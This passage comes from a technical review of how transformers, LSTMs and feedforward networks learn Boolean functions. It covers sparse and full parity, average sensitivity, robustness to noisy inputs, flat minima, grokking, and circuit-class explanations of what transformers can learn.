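The covering bound counts examples but not the computation needed to find the relevant positions. For the AND of 3 bits, finding them takes little computation because each position can be judged separately. Among 100 random strings, about 12 have the label 1, and the three relevant bits are 1 in all of them. An irrelevant bit has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of being 1 in all 12.

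This becomes much harder when more bits are relevant. *Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) considers ANDs of a fixed fraction of the bits. It proves that one gradient step can find them if training supplies intermediate answers, but no polynomial-time method can train the same model on final answers alone. An AND of 20 bits is 1 on only about one in a million uniformly random strings, so final answers would hardly ever give useful information.

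Parity labels are exactly balanced, and no single position gives any information about the label. The table compares the information needed to identify the relevant bits with nᵏ, the growth rate of the computation needed to learn parity by gradient descent.

| | 4 hidden bits out of 40 | 5 hidden bits out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible sets of positions | 91,390 | 75,287,520 |
| Information needed to pick one | 16.5 bits | 26.2 bits |
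| Fewest labels that could supply it | 17 | 27 |
| nᵏ | 2.56 million | 10 billion |

With 30 correctly labelled strings of 40 bits, the chance that even one wrong set of four positions fits all of them is less than 1 in 10,000. A simple program could test all 91,390 sets in well under a second, since it needs only two strings on average to rule out a wrong set.

Gradient descent can't use the examples in this way. According to *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), stochastic gradient descent needs on the order of nᵏ examples to learn the parity of k unknown bits out of n. This figure comes from a bound on methods that learn from correlations between the answer and other functions of the input, which don't help here because different parities are uncorrelated. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that ordinary feedforward networks need on the order of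 nᵏ⁻¹ steps when k is at least 2, which gives 64,000 steps for 4 bits out of 40. Neither figure includes constant factors, so they describe how the number of examples or steps grows but don't predict the length of any particular training run.

Edelman and colleagues nevertheless found that transformers can learn some sparse parities. With 3 hidden bits in strings of 10, 15 or 20 bits, the loss stayed at the level of guessing for a while, then fell abruptly to zero. Barak and colleagues (2022) saw such jumps in several architectures and, for feedforward networks, explained them by a signal that grows steadily while the loss stays flat. On strings of more than 50 bits, Edelman and colleagues could not get a transformer to learn any parity, even with about 20 million fresh examples. They left open why gradient descent works at all on a problem that seems to require something like exhaustive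 search.

### Transformers and LSTMs on the same tasks

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on full parity and on sparse parity, where the label depends on 4 of 40 bits. For each task they used five data sets, with 30,000 strings for training and 10,000 others for testing. They tuned the size and learning rate of both architectures extensively and reported the best test accuracy. They also tried several other sparse functions. In some experiments they mislabeled part of the training data but kept the test labels correct.

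| Function | Relevant bits | Wrong training labels | Transformer on new strings | LSTM on new strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full parity | 40 of 40 | None | Poor | Good |
| Sparse parity | 4 of 40 | None | Good | About 50% |
| Sparse parity | 4 of 40 | 5–20% | Perfect | About 50% |
| Sparse majority | 5 of 50–200 | 10–30% | Nearly perfect | Below 75% on the longer strings |
| Copying one bit | 1 of 100–700 | 10–30% | Nearly perfect | Below 75% on the longer strings |
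| Random rule | 5 of 50 | 10% | Perfect | Rarely above 75% |

A random rule labels each of the 32 possible five-bit patterns by coin toss. The transformers learned all ten random rules in the table. LSTMs also learned some random rules when every label was correct and the strings were shorter than 150 bits.

LSTMs memorised every training label in these sparse tasks, including the wrong ones, and on sparse parity they did no better than guessing on new strings. The functions they learned were much more sensitive than the correct ones. A transformer trained with 20 per cent wrong labels reached only 80 per cent accuracy on its training data but labelled every new string correctly. It had learned the rule without fitting the roughly 6,000 wrong labels. In some runs, however, transformers began to memorise wrong labels when trained for long enough.

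If 20 per cent of the labels are wrong, each label carries at most 0.28 bits of information, so identifying 4 positions out of 40 takes at least 60 examples instead of 17, which is still very few. But Gaussian elimination, which solves the problem quickly when all the labels are correct, no longer works. Edelman and colleagues note that the fastest known algorithms for noisy sparse parity take time of order n to a power proportional to k.

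In the clearest comparison, Bhattamishra and colleagues put both kinds of parity into one data set of 15,000 strings of 30 bits. If the first bit was 1, the label was the parity of the whole string (full parity), and if it was 0, the label was the parity of 4 hidden bits (sparse parity). The LSTM fitted all the training data, but on new strings it was almost always right about full parity and no better than chance on sparse parity. The transformer was nearly perfect on sparse parity and only 50 per cent accurate on full parity. Its training accuracy stayed around 75 per cent, which is what a network would get by learning one half of the data and guessing on the other.

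Neither the need to count positions nor weak regularisation explains the LSTMs' failure. An LSTM applies the same weights at every step, so to compute a sparse parity it has to track which position it has reached. A two-state machine can compute full parity, but one that also tracks its place in a 40-bit string needs about 80 states. Bhattamishra and colleagues removed the need to count by giving the LSTMs learned position vectors, but the LSTMs still memorised the training data. Stronger regularisation slowed the memorising, and even stronger regularisation prevented the LSTMs from fitting the training data at all. The transformers also succeeded with fixed position vectors, so their success did not depend on learned ones.

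### How far the advantage extends

The contrast appears only on longer strings. Both architectures learned both kinds of parity on strings of up to 20 bits. Beyond that length, transformers began to fail on full parity, for reasons given in the previous sections, and LSTMs began to overfit on sparse parity. Both architectures needed the Adam optimiser to learn either kind of parity, and neither succeeded with plain gradient descent.

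Bhattamishra and colleagues checked that transformers could learn every function of 3 bits in 50-bit strings with 10 per cent of the labels wrong. They could not get transformers to generalise well with 5 relevant bits out of 100, which they connect to the known difficulty of sparse parity. The table shows why a modest increase in size matters so much. From 4 bits in 40 to 5 bits in 100, the information needed rises by a factor of 1.6, while nᵏ rises by a factor of almost 4,000. Transformers did learn to compute the majority value of 5 bits out of 200, where each relevant bit agrees with the answer about 69 per cent of the time.

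Transformers also overfit when data is scarce. On the 4-out-of-40 task, some transformers learned the rule from 2,500 examples within 10,000 steps, but every transformer trained on 1,000 examples memorised them. Some of the deeper transformers also overfitted with 5,000 to 10,000 examples. Although 2,500 is far below nᵏ (40⁴, or 2.56 million), the computation is still on that scale. Each step processes a batch of 100 or 500 strings, so 10,000 steps process 1 or 5 million strings, counting repeats.

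Transformers lose their advantage over LSTMs when the positions of the relevant bits vary. Bhattamishra and colleagues inserted 2s at random among the zeros and ones and gave the networks no information about them. The label depended only on certain digits of the string that remained after removing the 2s. If the first and third of those digits are relevant, they are at positions 2 and 6 in 2102202221 and at positions 1 and 4 in 12002212. With 5 relevant digits, transformers and LSTMs both did well on parity up to a length of about 40 and on majority up to about 100, and both did badly on longer strings. Transformers were better only when the length hardly varied.

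Changing a digit in these strings can affect the output only if the digit is one of the relevant ones, so the functions still have low sensitivity in an informal sense. But an attention head can no longer select the right digits by position alone, because the network first has to count the digits before each one. This suggests that transformers do well on the fixed-length tasks at least partly because attention can pick out fixed positions. The experiments cannot show that low sensitivity causes the success, because every fixed-length sparse function tested has both low sensitivity and fixed relevant positions.

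### Comparison with feedforward networks

Feedforward networks have a separate weight for each position, so they don't have an LSTM's difficulty with locating the relevant bits. *Attention Learning is Needed to Efficiently Learn Parity Function* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) compares them with transformers theoretically and proves that a feedforward network needs at least on the order of n parameters to learn the parity of k hidden bits. Any position might matter, so the first layer needs at least one weight for each. Daniely and Malach (2020) had shown that on the order of n·k⁷·log k parameters are enough. For k = 4, this is more than 20,000 times n, ignoring constant factors.

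An attention head uses the same weights at every position, so it can work with fewer parameters. This saving applies when the position vectors are fixed, but most of the transformers described here learn a vector for each position, which alone adds a number of parameters proportional to n. Fewer parameters also don't necessarily mean fewer training steps.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared the two architectures in experiments. The task was again to find the parity of a hidden set of bits, but the set always contained half of the input bits, such as 8 out of 16. These functions are therefore not sparse, which makes them especially hard to learn. According to *Learning High-Degree Parities*, ordinary networks trained by gradient descent can efficiently learn parities of a fixed number of bits, but fail when the numbers of relevant and irrelevant bits both grow with string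 length.

With 10,000 training steps, the feedforward network learned strings of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The transformer, a small version of GPT, also reached 16 bits from 8,000 examples, but did worse with more examples. The table gives its accuracy on new strings. In the columns marked "longer training", the number of steps increased with the size of the training set, so each string came up about 320 times.

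| Training strings | 16 bits, 10,000 steps | 18 bits, 10,000 steps | 18 bits, longer training | 20 bits, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 90.2% | 53.7% | 49.4% | 51.1% |
| 8,000 | 100% | 75.7% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| 24,000 | 99.6% | 54.9% | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| 80,000 | 73.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 70.4% |
| 240,000 | – | – | 100% | 100% |
| New strings at every step | 50.1% | 50.0% | – | – |

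The transformer memorised the training strings when there were few of them, but when there were many and it trained for only 10,000 steps, it failed to fit even the training data. More data had also hurt one of Wen and colleagues' transformers. In this case, more data helped when the transformer trained for enough steps.

Paren attributes the slow training to the greater diversity of large data sets, but the results for 12-bit strings suggest that small data sets help because they sample the strings unevenly. Only 4,096 such strings exist, so a transformer that received newly drawn strings at every step saw each of them about 600 times, yet it did no better than chance. The transformer learned the rule perfectly from a training set of 8,000 draws, which contains about 86 per cent of the possible strings, some of them several times. This smaller set is hardly less diverse, but its unevenness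 gives small accidental correlations with the answer to functions that have none overall. Paren cites Liu and colleagues (2026), who explain the benefit of small data sets partly by such sampling biases.

Paren also trained both networks on data in which up to 40 per cent of the labels did not match the parity. The transformer was less affected by these errors, while the feedforward network tended to memorise them. When most labels were right, the feedforward network was better at learning parities of longer strings. Both differences grew with more data. The transformer's tolerance of wrong labels agrees with what Bhattamishra and colleagues found, but here it may not come from the architecture, because Paren trained only the transformer with dropout and weight decay, two common ways to reduce memorising.

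In another test, each input contained five short parities that matched the label 60 per cent of the time and a longer one that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both the feedforward network and the transformer usually failed to use the longer parity when it had 10 or more bits, because they could fit the training data without it. With unlimited examples, the feedforward network improved, but the transformer often got worse.

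Paren concludes that feedforward networks learned parities more efficiently than transformers, contrary to what the theory of Han and Ghoshdastidar might suggest. On a mixture of five parities of different lengths, the feedforward networks needed about a tenth as much computation, measured as parameters multiplied by training steps. However, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting, and Paren did not intend the experiments as a direct comparison. The theory also concerns long strings with few relevant bits, while Paren's single parities had at most 30 bits, half of them relevant. Paren's closest runs to the sparse case had 4 relevant bits out of 14 to 20, and in these the number of irrelevant bits usually made little difference unless training data was scarce.

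## Flat minima, robustness and noisy inputs

Researchers often link low sensitivity to low sharpness and to robustness, which here means accuracy on corrupted inputs, such as blurred photographs. Sharpness involves changes to the weights, while sensitivity and robustness involve changes to the input. Robustness also requires correct answers. A network that labels every string 0 has zero sensitivity, but it gets parity wrong on half of all strings.

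### What low sensitivity guarantees

Suppose that noise flips each bit of a random string independently with probability p, and that the correct label is still the label of the original string. For a network that computes f:

error on noisy strings ≤ error on clean strings + p · as(f)

In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues use this bound to explain why transformers trained on clean data tolerate noise later. The bound can be derived by applying the noise one bit at a time. The string is still uniformly random before each step, so noise in bit i changes the label with probability p times the share of strings on which flipping that bit changes the label. The probability that the final label differs from the original is at most the sum of these probabilities over all bits, which is p · as(f).

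With 1 per cent noise on 40-bit strings, the bound adds at most 4 percentage points of error for the parity of 4 bits, about 5 for majority and 40 for full parity. The exact probability that noise changes the label is:

½ − ½ · Σ (1 − 2p)^|S| · c(S)², summed over all sets S

This gives 3.9 per cent for the parity of 4 bits and 27.7 per cent for full parity. The sum in the formula is known as noise stability. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, propose it as a better measure of simplicity than average sensitivity, because it covers noise in all inputs at once and extends naturally to real numbers. They also argue that average sensitivity misses how unevenly language models depend on their input. In GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B, they found only 5 to 10 tokens out of 256 that each had at least a tenth of the total influence. (They contrast this with a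 theoretical limit of 1,024 tokens, but no more than ten tokens can each have a tenth of a total.)

Vasudeva and colleagues prove another bound on the probability that noise changes the label, ½ · (1 − (1 − 2p)^(m²)), where m is the maximum sensitivity over all strings. This bound can be much weaker than the one from average sensitivity. For majority on 40 bits, m is 21, so with 1 per cent noise the bound is almost 50 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent from average sensitivity. They conclude that transformers are more robust because they have low sensitivity. But both bounds apply to a function whatever network computes it, so the comparison with other architectures has to come from experiments.

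### Flatness is a separate property

For a linear model, which multiplies an input x by weights θ, a change to the input has the same effect as a certain change to the weights:

θ·(x + Δx) = (θ + Δθ)·x, where Δθ = (θ·Δx / |x|²) · x

Vasudeva and colleagues use this identity to motivate a link between sensitivity and sharpness. But the weight change depends on x, so a single change does not generally reproduce the effect of noise on every input. For transformers, Hahn and Rofin's theorem links high sensitivity to sharp minima, but it does not show that low sensitivity leads to flat minima.

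Sharpness also depends on how a network computes its function. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* found that transformers with hand-built weights were much sharper than trained ones at every degree and level of sparsity tested. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, gives an exact example for a published flatness measure based on a classifier's last layer. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes all the class scores by the same amount, so the predicted probabilities stay the same, but the flatness measure can grow without limit. Even switching between standard ways of writing the same classifier can double the measure on average.

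A flat minimum doesn't guarantee robustness either. Opazo considers three training examples that all have the input 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of ⅔. At this minimum, the slopes of the loss on the three examples cancel out, but none is zero. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 therefore raises the loss on an example with label 1 by 0.00232. A published robustness guarantee, which uses curvature but ignores the slope, limits the increase to 0.000011, less than 1/210 of the true figure.

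Opazo found the same problem in five image classifiers. For all 10,240 combinations of network and image, changing the last layer's input by up to 0.3 per cent in the direction that raises the loss fastest increased the loss by more than the curvature term predicted.

### Corrupted photographs

Vasudeva and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortion to the CIFAR-10 test images. The two vision transformers were more accurate than ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 on almost all 14 kinds of corruption. Their advantage on weather effects and digital distortion is more informative than their advantage on noise, which is expected because the sensitivity measure itself uses noise.

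These four networks differ in many ways besides sensitivity, so Vasudeva and colleagues also tried to lower the sensitivity of one of them, ViT-small, by two methods:

- **Augmentation:** they added noisy copies of the training images, with the original labels.
- **Regularisation:** they added noise to one random patch of each image and penalised the resulting change in the network's output.

For the standard and regularised networks, they also measured sharpness by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to the weights.

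| Training of ViT-small | Sensitivity | Average change in output | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0050 | 39.2 | 53% |
| Regularisation | 0.0026 | 9.0 | 40% |
| Augmentation | 0.0007 | – | – |

The first column shows the effect of input noise, and the other two show the effect of weight noise. Both methods lowered sensitivity and improved accuracy on corrupted images, especially noisy and blurred ones.

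This is better causal evidence than the comparison between architectures because the architecture stayed the same. But regularisation and augmentation changed more than sensitivity. Both exposed the network to noise during training, which could directly improve accuracy on noisy images. Vasudeva and colleagues also used higher learning rates for regularisation (0.16) and augmentation (0.2) than for standard training (0.1). The experiment shows that training with noise can make a vision transformer more robust, but not how much of the gain comes from lower sensitivity. To test whether sensitivity explains the gap between architectures, one could lower a convolutional network's sensitivity to that of a vision transformer and see whether the gap closes.

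The evidence on flatness is weaker because it comes from a comparison of only two networks. The average change in output fell by 77 per cent, but this measure depends on the scale of the outputs, so halving every output would halve the measure without changing any predictions. The share of predictions that changed doesn't depend on scale, and it fell by only a quarter. Regularisation lowered both sensitivity and sharpness, so the result can't show that one caused the other. Vasudeva and colleagues describe the link as a correlation and note that flatter minima do not always generalise better.

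### Sensitivity during grokking

In grokking, a network memorises its training data and starts to generalise only much later. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. They measured its sensitivity by adding a little noise to the vectors that represent the numbers.

| Epochs | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0–500 | Training accuracy reaches its maximum | Falls |
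| 500–3,000 | Test accuracy stays low | Rises |
| 3,000–9,800 | Test accuracy stays low | Falls steadily |
| After 9,800 | The network generalises | Rises, then falls |

From epoch 3,000 to 9,800, sensitivity changed considerably, while test accuracy and the overall size of the weights changed little. Measuring sensitivity can therefore reveal progress that does not show up in test accuracy.

Whether sensitivity rises or falls during training depends on the task. When Vasudeva and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on the parity of 4 bits out of 40, sensitivity rose while accuracy was still near 50 per cent. It settled at 0.1, the normalised sensitivity of the correct function, just as accuracy reached 100 per cent. A change in sensitivity is therefore hard to interpret without some idea of the solution the network is approaching.

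The two tasks also measure different things. In modular addition, changing either number always changes the answer. The fall in sensitivity therefore means that the network's calculation became less vulnerable to small errors in the number vectors, not that the network learned a less sensitive function of the numbers.

A progress measure doesn't show that lower sensitivity causes generalisation. Haris and colleagues tested the causal claim more directly by adding a term to the training loss that rewards noise stability. They report that it cut the training needed to generalise by about 35 per cent on algorithmic tasks, including modular addition and sparse parity, and by about 75 per cent on next-token prediction. This suggests that encouraging stability can speed up generalisation, although it does not show that ordinary grokking works the same way.

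### When the training inputs contain errors

Low sensitivity helps a network that has learned the right function to cope with noise, but it can be a disadvantage if the network has to learn that function from noisy inputs. Peters and colleagues generated random strings, labelled them correctly and then flipped each bit with probability p. The errors were therefore in the inputs, unlike in the experiments with wrong labels. They trained networks on the noisy strings and tested whether the networks labelled clean strings correctly.

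Transformers did well on the usual test functions. Peters and colleagues tested sparse majority with 3 relevant bits out of 50, and with 5 out of 20 or 40, using 2,000 training strings. They trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs at each noise level, with varied settings. Both learned reliably from clean strings. At modest noise levels, the median transformer beat the best LSTM and came close to the highest accuracy possible.

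For the parity of 4 bits out of 20, the training set had 5,000 strings. Many runs of both architectures failed, even without noise. Among settings where the two did about equally well on clean strings, only transformers could also learn from noisy ones.

These functions are unusual. The best guess on noisy data is the label that is more likely given the observed bits, and for most functions this can differ from the label the true rule gives those bits. For example, if the rule is the AND of 3 bits, each flipped with probability 0.25, and the observed string is 111, the chance that no bit was flipped is 0.75³, or 42 per cent. The best guess is therefore 0, although the AND of 111 is 1.

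| Number of ones in the noisy string | Chance that the original was 111 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 42.2% |
| 2 | 14.1% |
| 1 | 4.7% |
| 0 | 1.6% |

The chance that the correct answer is 1 is below half for every noisy string, so the best guess is always 0. Always answering 0 has a sensitivity of zero and is right for 87.5 per cent of noisy strings. AND, the true rule, has an average sensitivity of 0.75 and is right for only 85.5 per cent. More noisy data would strengthen the evidence for always answering 0. If the noise were below about 20.6 per cent, a reading of 111 would more likely than not be correct, and AND would again be the best guess.

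The parity of a noisy string is right whenever the noise flips an even number of the relevant bits. For k relevant bits, this happens with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2p)ᵏ, which is above ½ whenever p is below ½, so the parity of the noisy bits remains the best guess. With 4 bits and p = 0.25, that guess is right only 53 per cent of the time. Peters and colleagues cite a proof by Weinberger and Shayevitz (2018) that the majority of an odd number of noisy bits is also the best guess of the true majority.

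For random functions, noise usually makes the best guess less sensitive than the true rule. Peters and colleagues prove that for a random function of many bits, its average sensitivity is about:

(n/π) · arccos( 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²) )

This gives a sensitivity of 0.43n with 10 per cent noise, 0.30n with 25 per cent and 0.13n with 40 per cent, compared with 0.5n for the random function itself. The best guess was never more sensitive than the true rule for any function of up to 4 bits, or for any of several million random functions of 5 to 8 bits. But exceptions exist, and Peters and colleagues give one with 6 bits.

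They then trained transformers on 3,200 random functions that depended on 5 to 7 of 10 input bits, with noise of up to 30 per cent. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on new noisy strings and overfitted little. On clean strings, they succeeded only when the true rule and the best guess were similar in both sensitivity and accuracy on noisy data.

These failures could occur without a bias towards simple functions. With 5 relevant bits there are 32 patterns, so each appears about 156 times in 5,000 training strings. That is enough to find the best guess for each pattern, and any learner that minimises error on the noisy data will choose it. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that a larger gap in sensitivity tended to go with a larger gap in accuracy, so either could explain the failures.

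### A trap for low-sensitivity learners

To separate these explanations, Peters and colleagues chose a function for which the true rule and the best guess have almost the same accuracy on noisy data but differ in sensitivity. The function depends on 8 hidden bits out of 14 and equals 1 when exactly three or four of them are ones. With 20 per cent noise, the best guess is 1 when two, three or four of those bits are ones in the noisy string.

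| | True rule | Best guess on noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers 1 when the number of ones is | 3 or 4 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Expected accuracy on noisy strings | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| Average sensitivity | 3.5 | 2.6 |

The two rules disagree only when the noisy string has exactly two ones among the 8 bits. This happens in about 1,100 of the 10,000 training strings, and the less sensitive rule is right in only about 52 per cent of those. The transformers still moved towards the less sensitive rule and did not learn the true one. LSTMs also failed to learn the true rule, because they memorised the noisy training data.

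This is better evidence of a low-sensitivity bias than the random functions provide, but it comes from one function, with 19 runs per type of network. The less sensitive rule also has a slight advantage on noisy data. A stricter test would use a pair of rules where the more sensitive one has the advantage, and check whether transformers still learn the less sensitive one.

### Escaping the trap

Peters and colleagues next added a term to the loss that rewards sensitivity, −λ · as(f), where λ sets its strength. (Their abstract describes this as a penalty on high sensitivity, but the formula does the opposite.) With λ at about 1, transformers learned the true rule, which supports the view that a bias toward low sensitivity had kept them from learning it.

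The remedy is hard to use in practice because it works only for a narrow range of λ. Measuring accuracy on noisy strings isn't enough to find the right value, because the true rule is slightly less accurate on them than the trap. Choosing λ would require some clean examples or prior knowledge of how sensitive the true rule is.

It also fails when the best guess is clearly more accurate than the true rule. Peters and colleagues tested majority on 4 hidden bits out of 30, counting ties as 1, with 32 per cent noise. The best guess is 1 unless all four bits read 0. This guess has an average sensitivity of 0.5, compared with 1.5 for the true rule, and is about 2.2 points more accurate on noisy strings. Transformers typically failed to learn the true rule with any λ tested, and lost almost all of their advantage over LSTMs.

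The noisy data still contain information about the true rule, even when the best guess differs from it. In the AND example, a network that had learned the right probabilities would give a 42 per cent chance of a 1 for 111 and at most 14 per cent for any other string, so answering 1 whenever the probability exceeds 30 per cent would recover AND. More generally, noise multiplies the Fourier coefficient of each set S by (1 − 2p)^|S|. If p is known, dividing by this factor undoes the effect, but it also magnifies sampling errors, about 60 times for a set of 8 bits with 20 per cent noise.

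Peters and colleagues suggest that errors in training text could similarly make it harder for language models to learn arithmetic, but they did not test this. In their experiments with random functions, the true rule and the best guess usually coincided when noise was below about 10 per cent, and they accept that natural data may not be noisy enough for the problem to arise. Noisy training images may have helped Vasudeva and colleagues' networks because the noise was too weak to change an image's most likely label. Errors in real text are also probably correlated, which can make the best guess more sensitive than the true rule.

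## Where sensitivity fails to predict difficulty

Transformers struggle with very sensitive functions, but they don't necessarily learn insensitive ones easily. Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that if no string has a sensitivity above k, the function's values on strings with at most 2k ones determine all its other values. This limits how many such functions exist, and so how many examples a learner needs, but the limit is very loose. With k = 2 and 256 bits, there are about 178 million strings with at most four ones. Even with enough examples, gradient descent might not find the function.

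Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on 19 tasks to test what the models learn in practice. Sensitivity yields a prediction for nine of these tasks, and six of those predictions were correct.

### Nine tasks

Every model in the main experiment was a left-to-right transformer with four layers, a width of 256 and rotary position encodings, which make attention depend on how far apart two positions are. Input sizes were powers of two from 8 to 256, and training sets had between 256 and 65,536 examples. Altabaa and colleagues trained each model for 2,048 steps with 256 examples per step, and repeated each combination of settings with five random seeds.

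For most tasks, the score was accuracy rescaled so that the best constant answer gets 0 and perfect accuracy gets 100 per cent. The pass mark was 90 per cent, or 95 per cent accuracy when both labels are equally common. A task counts as easy if at least one of the 25 runs at size 256 passed. It is predicted to be hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to input length.

| Task | Prediction from sensitivity | Result |
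|---|---|---|
| AND or OR of all bits | Easy | Easy |
| Majority | Easy | Easy |
| Parity | Hard | Hard |
| AND or OR of hidden fixed positions | Easy | Easy |
| Parity of hidden fixed positions | Easy | Easy, but rarely learned from size 64 |
| Symbol at a named position | Easy | Easy |
| AND or OR of named positions | Easy | Hard, learned only up to sizes 16 to 64 |
| Parity of named positions | Easy | Hard |
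| Binary addition | Easy | Hard, learned only for short numbers |

Six correct predictions out of nine is unimpressive, since always predicting "easy" would get five right. Hahn and Rofin's theorem establishes only that highly sensitive functions have sharp minima, so the misses don't contradict it. Altabaa and colleagues therefore use "easy" to mean "not hard".

One of the six successes, AND, also depends on how one measures sensitivity. Over all 256-bit strings, its average sensitivity is almost zero, but its answer is 0 for all but one of them. To balance the answers, Altabaa and colleagues made each bit 1 with probability about 0.997, so that half the strings consisted entirely of ones. Flipping any bit of such a string changes the answer. On the training strings, the average sensitivity of AND is therefore about 128, as high as for a random function over all strings, yet the transformers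 learned it easily. The difficulty here evidently depends neither on sensitivity to changes that training strings rarely undergo nor on sensitivity on the training strings themselves.

### Fixed positions and named positions

The most revealing contrast is between two versions of parity. In one, the answer is the parity of two hidden positions, such as the 58th and the 251st, which are the same in every string. In the other, the positions vary from string to string, and two extra tokens at the end of each string specify them. The transformers failed to learn the second version, though it may look easier because the positions are given.

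For any pair of positions, the two versions compute the same function of the bits, with a sensitivity of 2. The tokens that name positions are not bits, so Altabaa and colleagues imagine them written in binary to apply the theory. At size 256, two positions take 18 bits, and at most 20 of the 274 bits in the whole input can then affect the answer, which is still low.

The difference is probably due to how much the network can learn from each example. With hidden positions, every example is evidence about the same pair. With named positions, there are 32,640 possible pairs at size 256, so even the largest training set has only about two examples of each. The network therefore has to learn a general way of looking up positions. Parity provides little training signal for this, because a network that looks up only one of the two bits does no better than guessing.

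AND is easier to learn than parity because a network that finds only one of the two bits can already do better than chance. In the version with two named positions, each bit is 1 with a probability of about 0.71, so that the answer is 1 about half the time. A network that gives one of the two bits as its answer is right 79 per cent of the time. Looking up a single symbol is easier still, because every position the network learns to find improves its accuracy directly. The results match this order. The transformers learned single lookups at every size and the AND of named positions at smaller sizes, but they did not learn the parity of named positions.

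Parity of hidden positions barely counted as easy. At each size from 64 upwards, at most one of the 25 runs succeeded. If the test had required most runs to succeed, sensitivity would have correctly predicted the difficulty of five tasks instead of six.

A separate test of length generalisation suggests that the difficulty lies in finding the positions. Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers on a mixture of sizes from 8 to 32, with the hidden positions among the first 20, and tested them on sizes up to 256. They tried three model sizes with nine position encodings, and five seeds for each of the 27 combinations. Some of these transformers computed the parity of the hidden positions correctly at every size up to 256. Learning the rule on short strings and carrying it over to long ones thus worked, while learning it directly on long strings almost always failed. (The separate test had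 more chances to succeed, since it covered many more designs.)

No position encoding worked for every task. Fixed sinusoidal encodings generalised on lookups among the first 20 positions. Encodings based on relative distance succeeded at finding the most recent earlier copy of a symbol, and only transformers without position encoding succeeded at matching brackets nested to any depth. Sensitivity can't predict these differences because it is a property of the function, not the network.

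### Addition

The prediction for addition concerns a different task from the one in the experiment. Altabaa and colleagues calculate sensitivity for checking a sum, where the input contains two numbers and a proposed total. Almost every proposed total is wrong and stays wrong after one flip, so the average sensitivity is tiny. In the experiment, however, the transformer had to write out the total. (The paper's text also lists sensitivity among the theories that predict addition to be hard, while its table and proof say the opposite.)

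Writing the total has low sensitivity too. Each bit of the total depends on the two bits above it and the carry from the right. Flipping either of those two bits always changes it. Flipping a bit one column to the right changes it half the time, two columns to the right a quarter of the time, and so on. With two bits in each column, its average sensitivity is less than 2 + 2 · (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 4, however long the numbers are. Sensitivity therefore fails to predict the difficulty of addition.

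The pass mark was stricter for addition than for the other tasks, though, because an answer counted as correct only if every bit was right. The sum of two 256-bit numbers has 257 bits, so if errors were independent, passing would require about 99.96 per cent accuracy on each bit. Accuracy on long numbers also kept improving with more data and varied widely between seeds. Altabaa and colleagues note that earlier work has taught transformers addition using specially designed position encodings.

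### Can transformers learn short parities?

Sensitivity correctly predicted that full parity would be hard, but transformers did worse on it than earlier work would suggest. With the largest training set, they got 50 to 59 per cent of 8-bit training strings right, even though there are only 256 such strings and each appeared about 2,048 times during training. Bhattamishra and colleagues had reported in 2022 that transformers learn parity on strings of up to 20 bits.

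| | Bhattamishra and colleagues | Altabaa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | All positions | Current and earlier positions |
| Layers | 1 to 6 | 4 |
| Width | 8 to 128 | 256 |
| Position encoding | Learned or fixed vectors | Rotary |
| Learning rate | Tuned between 0.000001 and 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Examples per step | 100 or 500 | 256 |

Tuning and training time probably explain the conflict better than left-to-right attention alone. Altabaa and colleagues used the same settings for every task, and their 2,048 training steps are few for parity, compared with the 100,000 in some of Hahn and Rofin's runs. Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformers also used left-to-right attention, and they learned parity from final answers on strings of up to 10 bits.

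Training set size may also matter, since Paren's results for 12-bit strings suggest that small, uneven samples make parity easier to learn. The 50 to 59 per cent result comes from training on 65,536 examples of 8-bit strings, where each string appears about 256 times, give or take 16, so the sample is nearly even.

The result shows only that one untuned design failed within a short training run, not that transformers can't learn 8-bit parity. It does support Altabaa and colleagues' view that the obstacle is training rather than expressivity, because a network of this size could memorise all 256 answers. They suspect sensitivity comes closest to the true cause, but the experiment doesn't rule out that parity is hard because partial knowledge of it is useless.

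### Circuits, counting programs and globality

Several rival theories start from what transformers can compute, and two of them use circuit classes. AC⁰ contains the functions that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates at most polynomial in the input length. TC⁰ also allows gates that check whether at least a set number of their inputs are 1. Majority and parity are both in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰.

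AC⁰ circuits can simulate transformers with hard attention, and TC⁰ circuits can simulate transformers with ordinary attention. These results are upper limits on what transformers can compute, so a transformer may still fail at a task inside the class. All nine tasks in the first table are in TC⁰, so predicting difficulty from membership in TC⁰ would label them all easy, which is correct for five. Predictions from membership in AC⁰ are also correct for five, because the prediction for parity becomes correct but the one for majority becomes incorrect.

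C-RASP is a programming language whose programs translate into transformers. At each position, a program can count how many positions so far meet some condition. It can also add, subtract and compare counts, and combine yes-or-no results. Majority is easy to write because the program only has to compare the number of ones with the number of zeros. No C-RASP program can compute parity for all lengths, because the language has no way to test whether a count is odd.

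No C-RASP program of fixed size can look up the bit at a given position in strings of every length. Suppose a program uses s counts. After it has read n bits, each count is between 0 and n, so there are at most (n + 1)^s combinations. The program must be able to return any of the n bits, so it needs a different combination for each of the 2ⁿ strings. Therefore s must be at least n/log₂(n + 1), which grows with n and is about 32 for 256 bits.

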